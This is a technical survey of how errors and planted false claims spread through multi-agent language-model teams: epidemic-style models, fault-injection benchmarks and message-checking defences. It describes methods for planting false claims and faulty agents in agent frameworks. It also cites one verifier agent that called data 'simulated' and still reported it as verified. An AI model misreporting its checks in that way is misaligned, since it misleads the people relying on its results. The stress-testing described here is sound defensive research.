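# Benchmarks for error propagation and cascades in multi-agent AI systems

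## What it means for an error to spread through a team of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It reads its instructions and the history of the task, calls a tool or sends a message, reads what comes back, and chooses its next step. A multi-agent system, or team, is two or more agents working on one task. For example, one might plan while another searches the web and a third checks the result. Developers divide the work partly because they expect a more reliable answer. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this expectation as a basic premise of these designs and then dispute it. An agent that reviews another agent's work may notice a mistake, but it may also accept the mistake and build on it. The team then ends with a wrong answer that several agents appear to support.

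### Agents and topologies

It can be hard to tell one agent from several, because a single model can also criticise and revise its own output. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish them by counting decision-making loops, so a model that plans, uses tools and reviews its own output inside one loop is a single agent. They define an agent system as the agents, the environment they share, a topology and an orchestration policy. The topology specifies which agents receive messages from which others. The policy determines how the team combines its agents' outputs, whether a coordinating agent may overrule the others, and when work stops.

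In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic, where the critic decides the final answer. In a star, messages pass through a central agent, the hub or orchestrator, which hands out subtasks and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent can read every other agent's messages. Meshes are often run as debates, in which the agents answer, read one another's answers, and revise over several rounds. In the loosest arrangement, independent workers never read each other's output, and an aggregator turns their outputs into one result. Some systems are hybrids, such as a star with some direct links between workers.

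An error spreads differently in each of these patterns. In a chain, an early error reaches the final output only if no later agent corrects it. A hub can stop a worker's error or send its own to every worker. In a mesh, an agent can receive the same wrong claim from several others at once, which can look like agreement. Independent workers cannot pass errors to one another, but whether one worker's error reaches the final output depends on how the aggregator combines their outputs. Kim and colleagues used an aggregator that joined the outputs without comparing them, so a single worker's mistake stayed in the result. A majority vote over the same topology would often have removed it.

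An agent's position in the team can matter more than its own error rate. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three systems that research a question and write a report with citations. In one of them, AI-Q, the orchestrator had one of the lowest error rates among the agents (30.9%), but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports traced back to it.

### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for describing how errors spread comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose parts sometimes go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause"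 of an error, which means that somebody has to decide what counts as the cause.

Suppose a chain of three agents writes a briefing on a company. The first agent reads a web page that gives last year's revenue as $48 million, when the true figure is $4.8 million. The misprint is the fault. Once the agent copies the figure into its notes, the notes contain an error. If the second agent calculates a growth rate from it, the error has propagated, and if the finished briefing recommends the company because of that growth, the team has failed. If the briefing had not needed the revenue, the error would have stayed in the notes and done no harm. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

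Their scheme is recursive. When component A delivers wrong output to component B, A has failed, and that failure is a fault for B. Applied to agents, this would make every wrong message a failure, a fault and the carrier of an error at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the terms by defining failure relative to the task specification and calling a deviation inside the run an error.

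An error spreads when another agent adopts a false claim, not merely when the claim reappears. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim or its conclusion would not hold without it. An agent that writes "the $48 million figure looks wrong" repeats the figure without adopting it. Automatic scoring can easily miss this distinction. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a trip-planning team of a planner, a booking agent and an adviser, and found that the judge model, a language model that grades the outputs, had counted errors against agents that were only reporting them.

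Amplification means that an error grows in reach or severity as it passes through the team. In the briefing, one wrong number might produce a wrong growth rate, a wrong ranking and a wrong recommendation. Amplification has no common unit, and Kim and colleagues use two measures. The first is the team's rate of unsolved tasks divided by a single agent's rate, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. The second is an estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, and it ranges from about 4 to 17. Readers who see only the second figure could easily mistake it for a count of wrong answers.

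A cascade is propagation that reaches much of the team or makes the task fail. Xie and colleagues precisely define one version, false consensus, which occurs when the average share of agents that have adopted the claim rises above a threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. Researchers choose the threshold themselves, so they can disagree about whether the same run was a cascade.

A team can counter an error through detection, containment and recovery. Detection means that something signals the error; Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error latent. Containment stops the error before it reaches further agents or the final result. Recovery restores a correct state. If the third agent in the example remarks that the revenue looks odd and carries on, the team has detected the error but neither contained it nor recovered from it. If the agent leaves the growth rate out of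 the briefing, it has contained the error, but the notes are still wrong and the next agent to open them will read the same figure. Resilience, the ability to keep or regain correct results when faults occur, depends on all three steps.

Wang and colleagues show that a team of agents can detect an error without correcting it. They examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs. The team responded in some way in 34, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the error. Typically it changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem returned in another form. However, the study was unlikely to find a complete repair, because it sampled only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each whose consequences reached the end. The annotator was a language model, and its agreement with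 human annotators was not checked.

### Why nothing crashes

Conventional distributed programs exchange data in fixed formats. If a field is missing or a reply arrives too late, the receiving program raises an exception and somebody gets an alert. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAS-FIRE* that natural language removes this safeguard, because a false sentence is as well formed as a true one. "Revenue was $48 million" parses whether or not the figure is correct. Some of the faults they plant in agent teams are still easy to detect, such as malformed tool calls, which fail as soon as a program tries to read them. But their planted hallucinations, which replace a verified fact with a plausible false one, raise no exception.

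The next agent to read the message therefore has to catch the error, and it may not. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent built on a language model typically accepts flawed input as valid, where a human colleague might stop to check it. This is an analyst's generalisation, but it fits the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' sample. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in some agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

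A second reader also helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists using one model for every agent as a risk factor, since the copies share blind spots. The problem predates language models. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical duplicate channels protect against hardware faults, assuming that components fail independently, but not against a reproducible design fault, which every copy contains. Protecting against design faults requires separately designed versions.

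Validating and standardizing the messages between agents may recover some of the lost protection. Barrak compared a plain chain of agents with one that validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. Accuracy rose in 17 of 24 combinations of models and question sets, by as much as 36 percentage points, and fell slightly in five. Because the format and the validation changed together, their effects cannot be separated.

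### Two teams with the same score

Evaluations of a team usually count correct final answers. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that different patterns of adopting and correcting errors can lead to the same verdict of right or wrong. In a made-up example, two teams each have a first agent that answers and a checker that may correct the answer.

| | Team A | Team B |
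|---|---|---|
| First agent wrong, out of 100 ordinary runs | 30 | 10 |
| Errors that the checker corrects | 20 | 0 |
| Final answers correct | 90 | 90 |
| Final answers correct if all 100 runs start with a planted error | about 67 | 0 |

If a checker never spoils a right answer, the team's final accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the first agent's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the checker corrects. Team A, with *e* = 0.3 and *c* = 2/3, and Team B, with *e* = 0.1 and *c* = 0, both have a final accuracy of 0.9. Planting an error in every run sets *e* to 1, so final accuracy equals *c*, which is 2/3 for Team A and 0 for Team B. Avižienis and colleagues call *c* coverage, the probability that a protective technique works given that the error has occurred.

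Teams A and B do equally well on ordinary tasks, although B's first agent makes a third as many mistakes as A's. If harder tasks pushed both first agents to an error rate of 50%, Team A would still get about 83 runs in 100 right, while Team B would get 50.

Ordinary runs also provide little evidence about B's checker, which had only ten chances to correct an error. A checker that corrects one error in five on average would miss all ten about 11% of the time. Planting errors gives the checker more chances, but the results apply to natural errors only if the checker handles both kinds alike. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones if they are clumsy, or harder if they are carefully made to look plausible.

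The example leaves out the damage that a checker can do. At each handoff, Barrak counts a repair when an agent corrects a wrong answer from the stage before and a harm when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. With *h* as the harm rate, accuracy becomes (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*) + *ec*. Harm can outweigh repair, as *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) found in 371 grade-school maths problems from one run of ChatEval, a system in which agents in different roles discuss an answer. The discussion corrected 6 wrong first answers, but 36 right first answers ended up wrong. In one of those 36 cases, the first answer and the last agent's answer were both 12, which was correct, but the system returned 10, so the harm need not come from one agent misleading another. A test that plants an error in every run would miss such harm because the checker never receives a right answer, so the test also needs runs without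 planted errors.

Real teams can look as alike as A and B. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) used a set of maths problems of the same kind to compare several ways for one agent to pass its work to another before the second revised its answer. Estimated accuracy ranged only from 94.68% to 94.79%, although the methods differed in how often they corrected wrong answers and how often they preserved right ones. Most of the problems were easy enough that all the agents answered them correctly from the start, and those problems dominate the average.

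Researchers have several ways to study the errors behind that average. Xie and colleagues use a mathematical model to predict whether a small error will grow or die out in a given topology. Jia and colleagues plant faults to measure how well a team copes with a known disturbance, and Yu and colleagues compare paired runs, one disturbed and one not, to trace where the disturbance goes. Kim and colleagues compare team structures on ordinary tasks, which can show developers which structure completes more work. Evidence of how errors arise when nobody plants them comes from records of failed runs, like those Wang and colleagues read.

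## Mathematical models of how errors spread

The simplest model of a team multiplies its agents' success rates. If each of ten agents in a chain does its step correctly 95% of the time, and every step has to be right, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A chain of twenty such agents would succeed about 36% of the time. For a ten-agent chain to reach 90%, each agent would have to be right about 99% of the time.

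This calculation assumes that agents never repair earlier mistakes. Suppose instead that each agent introduces an error into correct work 5% of the time and repairs wrong work 20% of the time. Accuracy after ten steps is about 81%. It never falls below 80%, however long the chain grows, because at 80% the agents repair as many errors as they introduce.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas copies of one model share weaknesses. With each of the ten agents right 95% of the time, the chain would succeed in 95% of runs if their mistakes always fell in the same runs, but in only 50% if no two mistakes ever did. The team's failure rate therefore depends on how the agents' mistakes overlap as well as on their individual error rates.

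Compared with independent mistakes, mistakes that coincide make a chain of agents more reliable but a majority vote less reliable. For example, if five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 5% of the time when their mistakes always coincide.

### Workers with and without a hub

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) applies similar arithmetic to a team that divides a job into separate subtasks. Each of *n* workers independently makes an error with probability *p*, and the team fails if any error survives into the final result. Banu defines amplification as the team's failure probability divided by *p*. If nobody checks the workers, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is never more than *np*, so amplification is at most *n*. If a hub checks their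 work and catches a share *d* of the errors, each worker's error survives with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the upper limit drops to *n*(1 − *d*).

With five workers and an error rate of 5%, the unchecked team fails 22.6% of the time, an amplification of about 4.5. A hub that catches 70% of the errors reduces failures to 7.3% and amplification to about 1.5.

The 4.5 figure compares five workers on five subtasks with one agent on one subtask. A single agent that did all five subtasks at the same error rate would also fail 22.6% of the time, so the figure is not evidence that dividing the job made the result worse. Developers also cannot work out *d* from measured amplification. Kim and colleagues report amplification of 17.2 for teams without a hub and 4.4 for teams with one, but Banu warns that these are averages over different tasks, not values to put into these formulas.

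The model also assumes that the hub makes no mistakes. If the hub independently ruined the final result in 5% of runs, the team of five would fail 11.9% of the time, and amplification would rise from 1.5 to 2.4. If it ruined more than about 17% of runs, the team would do better without it. Researchers disagree about whether hubs protect real teams.

The workers in Banu's model never read one another's output. Banu notes that when one agent does continue another's work, the handoff can lose information. The receiver sees only a message or a summary and has to reconstruct the rest, and a wrong reconstruction becomes the next agent's starting point. The formulas for separate workers leave out this kind of error, as well as errors that spread when one agent accepts another's false claim.

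### A false claim as an infection

Xie and colleagues use a model from epidemiology to describe how a false claim spreads between agents over a series of rounds. For each agent *i*, the number *sᵢ*(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for the probability that the agent holds the claim in round *t*. The coverage, *S*(*t*), is the average of these numbers over the team. The matrix *A* records the topology, with *aᵢⱼ* equal to 1 if agent *i* can read agent *j*'s messages and 0 otherwise.

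Two further numbers describe how agents react. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent takes up the claim in one round after reading it from one neighbour that holds it. The correction rate δ is the rate at which agents that hold the claim drop it again. When correction is weak, each agent's value changes as follows:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*aᵢⱼsⱼ*(*t*))]

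The product over the neighbours *j* is the probability that the agent resists all of them. If β is 0.37, an agent with one infected neighbour has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. With three infected neighbours, it resists all three with probability 0.63³, or 0.25, so its chance of adoption is 75%.

The formula treats each neighbour as a separate chance of infection, and its constant β cannot represent how a reader reacts when several neighbours repeat a claim from the same source. Three agents that all copied the claim from one message provide no more evidence than a single agent. A careful reader would discount the repetition, but a careless one might take it for independent confirmation and adopt the claim more readily than the formula predicts.

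While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ. The spectral radius of the matrix, ρ(*A*), measures how quickly the number of message routes grows as the routes get longer. In a mesh of five agents, every agent can send to four others, so each extra step multiplies the routes by four and ρ is 4. In a two-way star of five agents, the hub can send to four workers but each worker can send only to the hub, so every two steps multiply the routes by four and ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, the routes end at the last agent, so ρ is 0.

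Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In the mesh, βρ is 0.4, which exceeds δ, so the claim spreads. In the star, βρ is 0.2, which is below δ, so the claim dies out even though β and δ are the same as in the mesh.

### Why short chains fail anyway

According to this condition, a claim can never grow in a one-way chain. But when Xie and colleagues planted a claim in two frameworks that run agents in a chain, it reached an average of 89% of agents in one and 100% in the other.

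The paper's appendix gives no sign of hidden return links, which could have explained this by creating loops and raising ρ above 0. In the chain used to calibrate the model, each of the five agents sends only to the next. The two frameworks also pass work only forward, although a later agent can read the output of several earlier ones. These extra links shorten the claim's path to the end but leave ρ at 0.

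The condition is misleading here because it describes growth over many rounds, while a claim needs only four steps to pass through five agents. The full update formula does predict the spread. If the first agent holds the claim, β is 0.9 and no agent corrects anything, average coverage reaches 92% after four rounds, even though ρ is 0. A developer who compared topologies by ρ alone would rate a chain as perfectly safe even though its last agent, which writes the answer, would probably hold the claim. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

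### How well the model fits

To calibrate the model, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many others repeated it. They ran each topology 20 times, with five agents and five rounds. In a chain with some return links, the product formula had a mean squared error of 0.0045, compared with 0.0104 for an alternative formula for combining exposures.

This is a weak test. The researchers chose β and δ to fit an average curve with only four points. They also gave every agent in the model the same starting value, so the fit does not test whether the model tracks a claim from where it entered. Because a codeword has no meaning, agents that repeat it are copying text, which may be a poor guide to how readily they would rely on a false statement.

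The researchers also fitted the model to logs of deliberate attacks on six software frameworks for building agent teams, and the table gives the resulting values of β and δ. The table's last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in an agent's instructions and measured the final share of agents that had adopted it.

| Framework | Topology | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final adoption of the outdated notice |
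|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 100% |
| CrewAI | star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 100% |
| LangGraph | star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 100% |
| AutoGen | mesh | 0.363 | 0.002 | 100% |
| CAMEL | mesh | 0.270 | 0.010 | 100% |

The correction rates (δ) are all close to zero, so βρ exceeds δ in any topology that contains a loop, and the growth condition hardly distinguishes between teams with such topologies. Xie and colleagues intend β to describe the agents and *A* to describe the architecture, but β varies more than fourfold and differs widely between frameworks with the same topology. It seems to reflect features of a framework that *A* leaves out, such as how it presents one agent's message to the next. If so, a value fitted to one team would be of little use for predicting another. The fit is also rough, with an average squared error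 of 0.029 on the attack logs, or a typical gap of about 17 percentage points between predicted and observed coverage.

### What the planted claims did

The outdated notice reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some with a reviewer agent. In the chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped once the hub adopted the notice and sent it to the workers, and in the meshes the notice took at most three message steps to spread. Each team had only three or four agents. The notice arrived as part of an agent's own instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than a message from another agent. The experiment therefore shows how far a claim can spread once an agent has accepted it, but gives little evidence of how often agents make such errors unprompted. In most of the frameworks, false claims that an attacker had made to look credible spread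 far more often than plainly stated ones.

In both star frameworks, a false claim planted in the hub infected the whole team. When Xie and colleagues planted it in a worker instead, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The model predicts the direction of this difference because it gives each agent a weight that reflects its influence on early growth. But in a star of four agents, the hub's weight is only about 1.7 times a worker's, while the measured infection rates differ by factors of about 6 and 10. One possible reason in LangGraph is that the supervisor decides which worker acts next, so a worker that holds a false claim may get little chance to pass it on. The model doesn't account for this, because its matrix records which links exist but not how often the team uses them.

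Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, as agents build plans and code on top of them. They intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a workflow and counted the rounds of contaminated output before each intervention. The averages were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9. This count measures how much material would need rechecking, but it will always rise with delay as long as the error persists. To show that agents resist late corrections, the researchers would have to report how often the agents recovered after each intervention.

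### Whether extra links increase the risk

In Xie and colleagues' model, adding links can only help a claim spread. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that this depends on what happens to the existing links when an agent gains another recipient.

The model places each agent in one of four states: it has not encountered the claim, has received it but not passed it on, is asserting it, or has rejected it and still has the correction available. Agents can check a claim before they repeat it, retract it afterwards, or lose the correction and become vulnerable again. The rates of these changes determine a reproduction number, which measures how many new agents one infected agent infects at the start. The claim tends to spread if this number is above 1. For identical agents, it equals *q*τρ(*A*), where *q* is the chance that an exposed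 agent takes up the claim and τ is the exposure that one link carries while the sender is asserting it.

If τ stays the same for every link, a denser network has a higher reproduction number, as in the model of Xie and colleagues. If each sender instead divides a fixed total exposure *b* among its recipients, an agent with twice as many recipients has half as much influence on each. The reproduction number is then *qb*, which does not depend on the topology as long as every agent has at least one recipient.

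Constant exposure per link is probably closer to how a shared chat works, since every agent receives the whole message no matter how many others read it. But an agent that reads twenty messages may pay less attention to each. Each message's influence would then depend on how many messages the receiver gets, which neither version of the model represents.

Links also let agents compare answers, a benefit that a pure infection model ignores. Niu and colleagues calculate how many neighbours an agent needs for a majority vote among itself and its neighbours to reach a chosen accuracy. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and reaching 90% accuracy requires 16 neighbours per agent. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, τ is 0.12 and *q* is one third, the reproduction number stays below 1 only when each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours. Between 16 and 24 neighbours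 would therefore satisfy both requirements. If *q* were two thirds, no number of neighbours would satisfy both. The vote calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently, and agents that tend to make the same mistakes would need more neighbours or might never reach the target.

A reproduction number above 1 does not make a cascade certain. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks among 32 agents and counted a cascade when at least seven agents had asserted the claim. With *q* at one third and constant exposure per link, 16 neighbours gave a reproduction number of 0.64, and 4.6% of runs became cascades. With 30 neighbours, the reproduction number rose to 1.20, but still only 19.6% of runs became cascades. When senders had a fixed budget and the reproduction number stayed at 1.2, the share of runs that became cascades still varied with the number of neighbours, from 15.8% to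 28.2%.

Niu and colleagues then tested the effect of adding links between six copies of the language model grok-4.3, using 36 fictional questions with two possible answers. One agent always asserted the wrong answer. In the first step, an average of 0.667 neighbours accepted it when each agent had two neighbours, 1.333 when each had four, and 1.667 when each had five. These numbers follow from the experiment's design, so they are not strong support for the mathematical model. Each agent had its own correct source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and saw the false report with a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the more reliable source, or answered that they were unsure when the two were equal. Only two of the six reliability values were below 0.80, so one third of the exposed agents accepted the false answer whatever the topology. As Niu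 and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tests whether grok-4.3 follows an instruction and cannot estimate how susceptible it is to ordinary errors.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) replaces the constant adoption probability with a variable one. In this model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source is confident or well placed in the network, and less likely if the two agents' answers disagree. In the experiments, six agents built on three different language models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds.

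In ordinary runs, the error rate in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first, so discussion removed slightly more errors than it added. When three kinds of attack planted errors in the same kind of team, the ratio rose to between 1.12 and 1.45. Rates of spread measured with planted claims may therefore overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes.

Jamshidi also compared topologies under attack:

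| Topology | Reproduction number | Errors in last round ÷ first round | Cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most of the links) | 1.21 | 1.45 | 5.6 |

This ranking conflicts with the model of Xie and colleagues. Removing links from a network cannot raise ρ, so if β is the same everywhere, the fully connected team should be the most vulnerable. Instead, errors grew most in the network with fewer links and more prominent hubs. That would make sense if agents give more weight to a well-connected source, as Jamshidi's formula assumes. However, the differences are small, and a scale-free network of six agents can have only one or two hubs.

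The result for the ring is also odd because errors grew by 18% despite a reproduction number of 0.86, which should mean that they die out. Jamshidi's equations suggest that this happens because agents also produce new errors in each round. Suppose the error rate is 10% in the first round, and each later round carries over 86% of the previous rate and adds two percentage points of new errors. By the fifth round the rate is about 12%, an increase of 19%. The reproduction number tracks only existing errors, while the ratio between the first and last rounds also includes new ones. A benchmark that reported only one of these measures could rate the same ring as safe or unsafe, depending on which it used.

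### Checking messages between agents

If developers cannot change which agents communicate with each other, they can still try to lower β. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts each message before the next agent reads it. The layer splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence to be rewritten. The remaining claims are uncertain, and their treatment depends on the mode. The fastest mode labels them as unverified, the balanced mode checks those from hubs and other influential agents against outside evidence, and the strict mode checks them all.

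The researchers planted false claims in three frameworks and compared the layer with simpler defences. They counted a run as usable if the team finished its task and the result did not contain the planted claim.

| Defence | Planted claim absent from result | Usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
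| Layer, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Filter that replaces unsafe messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard on the order in which agents act | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The last two defences kept the claim out of most results, but mainly in runs where the team produced nothing usable. A benchmark that scored only the absence of the claim would rate them far above self-review, although self-review led to at least twice as many usable results. The layer's fastest mode provides most of the benefit. The strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens and raises the share of usable results by five percentage points. These averages include some weaker results. In one setting on LangGraph, the fastest mode kept the claim out of only 58% of results.

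Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs ended free of the claim. When the layer identified suspicious claims but could not block them or send them back, the share rose only to 3.1%, even though the agents used almost five times as many tokens.

The growth condition poorly explains why the full layer works. On LangGraph and AutoGen, the fastest and strict modes reduced β to between 0.04 and 0.07, but βρ still exceeded δ in all four cases, so the claim should have kept spreading. Final coverage was only 4% to 18% because the layer slowed the claim enough that the task ended before it had spread far. Coverage might have been higher in a longer task.

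The layer's success also depends on having evidence to check claims against. In these tests it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but a deployed team may have no record that contradicts a new false claim. The comparison included no runs without a planted claim, so it did not measure how much the layer would harm correct work.

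## Benchmarks that plant faults and score the final result

A mathematical model can predict how far a false claim should spread, but it cannot show whether a real team would still finish its task. Researchers test this by fault injection: they plant a known fault on purpose and check the final result. Engineers have long done the same with hardware and ordinary software, because rare failures would otherwise take too long to appear. A test of an agent team usually has four steps:

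1. Run the team on a set of tasks without a planted fault, and record which tasks it solves.
2. Choose a fault, such as a wrong line of code, and a place for it, such as the message from the programmer to the tester.
3. Run the same tasks again with the fault in place, and confirm that it reached its target.
4. Compare the final results with those of the clean runs.

The details of each step affect the score. For example, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults (2026)* distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. An agent that only retries will survive a transient fault but not a permanent one. Some planned faults also never happen. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 runs with faults, but 318 ended before the fault was due and were left out of the analysis. They also passed the messages of the clean runs, unchanged, through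 the same interception software, so that the software itself could not explain a difference between clean and faulty runs.

A benchmark that counts only the tasks a team solved in clean runs can report chance failures as damage from the planted fault. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will solve about 80 in the clean runs. If it tries those 80 again without a fault, it will solve about 64, and the benchmark would report a 20% loss. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating the clean runs.

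### One faulty agent in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different team structures cope when one agent keeps making mistakes. It creates faulty agents in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model read an agent's role description, list errors that the other agents would be unlikely to notice, and write a new description that includes them. The agent then makes the errors itself. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and rewrites its messages instead. By default, it changes 20% of the lines or sentences in every message from that agent.

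AutoTransform simulates an incompetent colleague more closely than AutoInject does, but it is harder to control. When the researchers asked an agent running on GPT-3.5 to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines of code, it put them in 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5%, with individual results ranging from 0% to 90%. They therefore used AutoInject to study how the number and type of errors affect a team.

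The experiment covered two systems for each of three structures. The linear systems, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, are chains. In the flat systems, Camel and SPP, the agents exchange messages in both directions. The hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, combine discussion among some agents with oversight by another. In MAD, for example, two agents debate and a judge decides. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 maths questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming problems. This table averages the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and for both ways of creating a faulty agent:

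| Structure | Average score without faults | Drop in points | Share of the clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 5.5 | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives the hierarchical drop as 5.5%, meaning 5.5 percentage points averaged over both models. Its conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2%, which are percentages of the clean score for GPT-3.5 alone.

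The ranking covers only two systems per structure, so it may reflect the particular systems more than their structures. On the programming problems, with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, hierarchical AgentVerse fell from 72.6% to 49.4% and linear MetaGPT from 50.0% to 26.8%, a loss of 23.2 points each. MAD, the other hierarchical system, lost only 8.5 points, so it accounts for most of the hierarchical advantage on these problems. In MAD, a second debater without a planted fault answers the same question, and the judge sees both answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that it helps when a higher-level agent can compare several versions of an answer. If that explains MAD's smaller loss, a hierarchical system without a second answer might do no better than a linear one.

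The main experiment also planted faults only in agents that carry out the work, such as the coder or one of the debaters, and never in the agent in charge. Programming accuracy was somewhat lower when the fault was in an agent that assigns work. In MetaGPT, it was 26.8% with a faulty coder and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. In Camel, it was 29.3% with a faulty assistant and 25.3% with a faulty user agent, which gives the assistant its instructions.

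Huang and colleagues then made two AgentVerse agents faulty at once and tested the system on the 50 maths questions. The number of correct answers is in brackets.

| Faulty agents | AutoInject | AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% (14) | 28.0% (14) |
| Solver | 20.0% (10) | 16.0% (8) |
| Solver and critic | 14.0% (7) | 14.0% (7) |
| Solver and planner | 12.0% (6) | 2.0% (1) |

The researchers conclude that a faulty planner does the most damage because it sets the direction for the whole team. The AutoInject results barely support this, since the team got only one more question wrong with a faulty planner than with a faulty critic. The AutoTransform results are more convincing, with a difference of six questions, but the question set is small.

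Corrupting more messages lowered programming accuracy more than adding errors to each corrupted message. With errors in 20% of the lines, average accuracy fell from 60.6% to 39.2% as AutoInject raised the share of corrupted messages from 20% to 100%. When it corrupted only 20% of messages, accuracy was 53.1% with errors in 40% of the lines and 53.8% with errors in 60%. Three of the six systems improved between 40% and 60%, probably because so many errors in one message prompted other agents to ask for a correction.

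A planted error can even improve the result. In one Camel run, the assistant's code for calculating Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake, and AutoInject added another just below it. The user agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the assistant fixed both when it rewrote the code. Without the planted error, the user agent might not have asked for a correction.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences to make teams more resilient. The Challenger adds an instruction for every agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. AutoTransform had reduced Self-collaboration's programming accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Using both defences raised accuracy to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss. But these defences work on message content, and other kinds of faults can defeat them.

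### Fifteen faults and four scores

Jia and colleagues cover a wider range of faults in their benchmark, MAS-FIRE. They plant 15 types in three ways:

| How they plant the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Unclear role; blind trust in another agent; contradictory task; vague task |
| Rewrite what an agent produces or remembers | Impossible plan; missing requirement; hallucination; wrong tool; wrong tool input; malformed tool input; lost memory; over-compressed history |
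| Redirect messages | Message returned to its sender; message repeated many times; message sent to unrelated agents |

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, writes the changes that require understanding the text, such as a plausible false fact. Simple programs make the rest, for instance by deleting old messages or removing a bracket from a tool call.

MAS-FIRE uses four scores. As a made-up example, suppose a team solves 80 of 100 tasks in clean runs, and researchers plant a fault in those 80. The team reacts in 50 of the runs, perhaps by asking for a correction or retrying. It corrects the fault in 40 of those 50 runs and solves the task in 36 of the 50. It doesn't react in the other 30 runs, but still solves the task in 6 of them.

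| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness score (*RS*) | Tasks solved with the fault ÷ tasks solved without it | 42 ÷ 80 = 52.5% |
| Occurrence rate (*O*) | Runs with a reaction ÷ runs with a planted fault | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% |
| Local success rate (*L*) | Runs in which the reaction corrected the fault ÷ runs with a reaction | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
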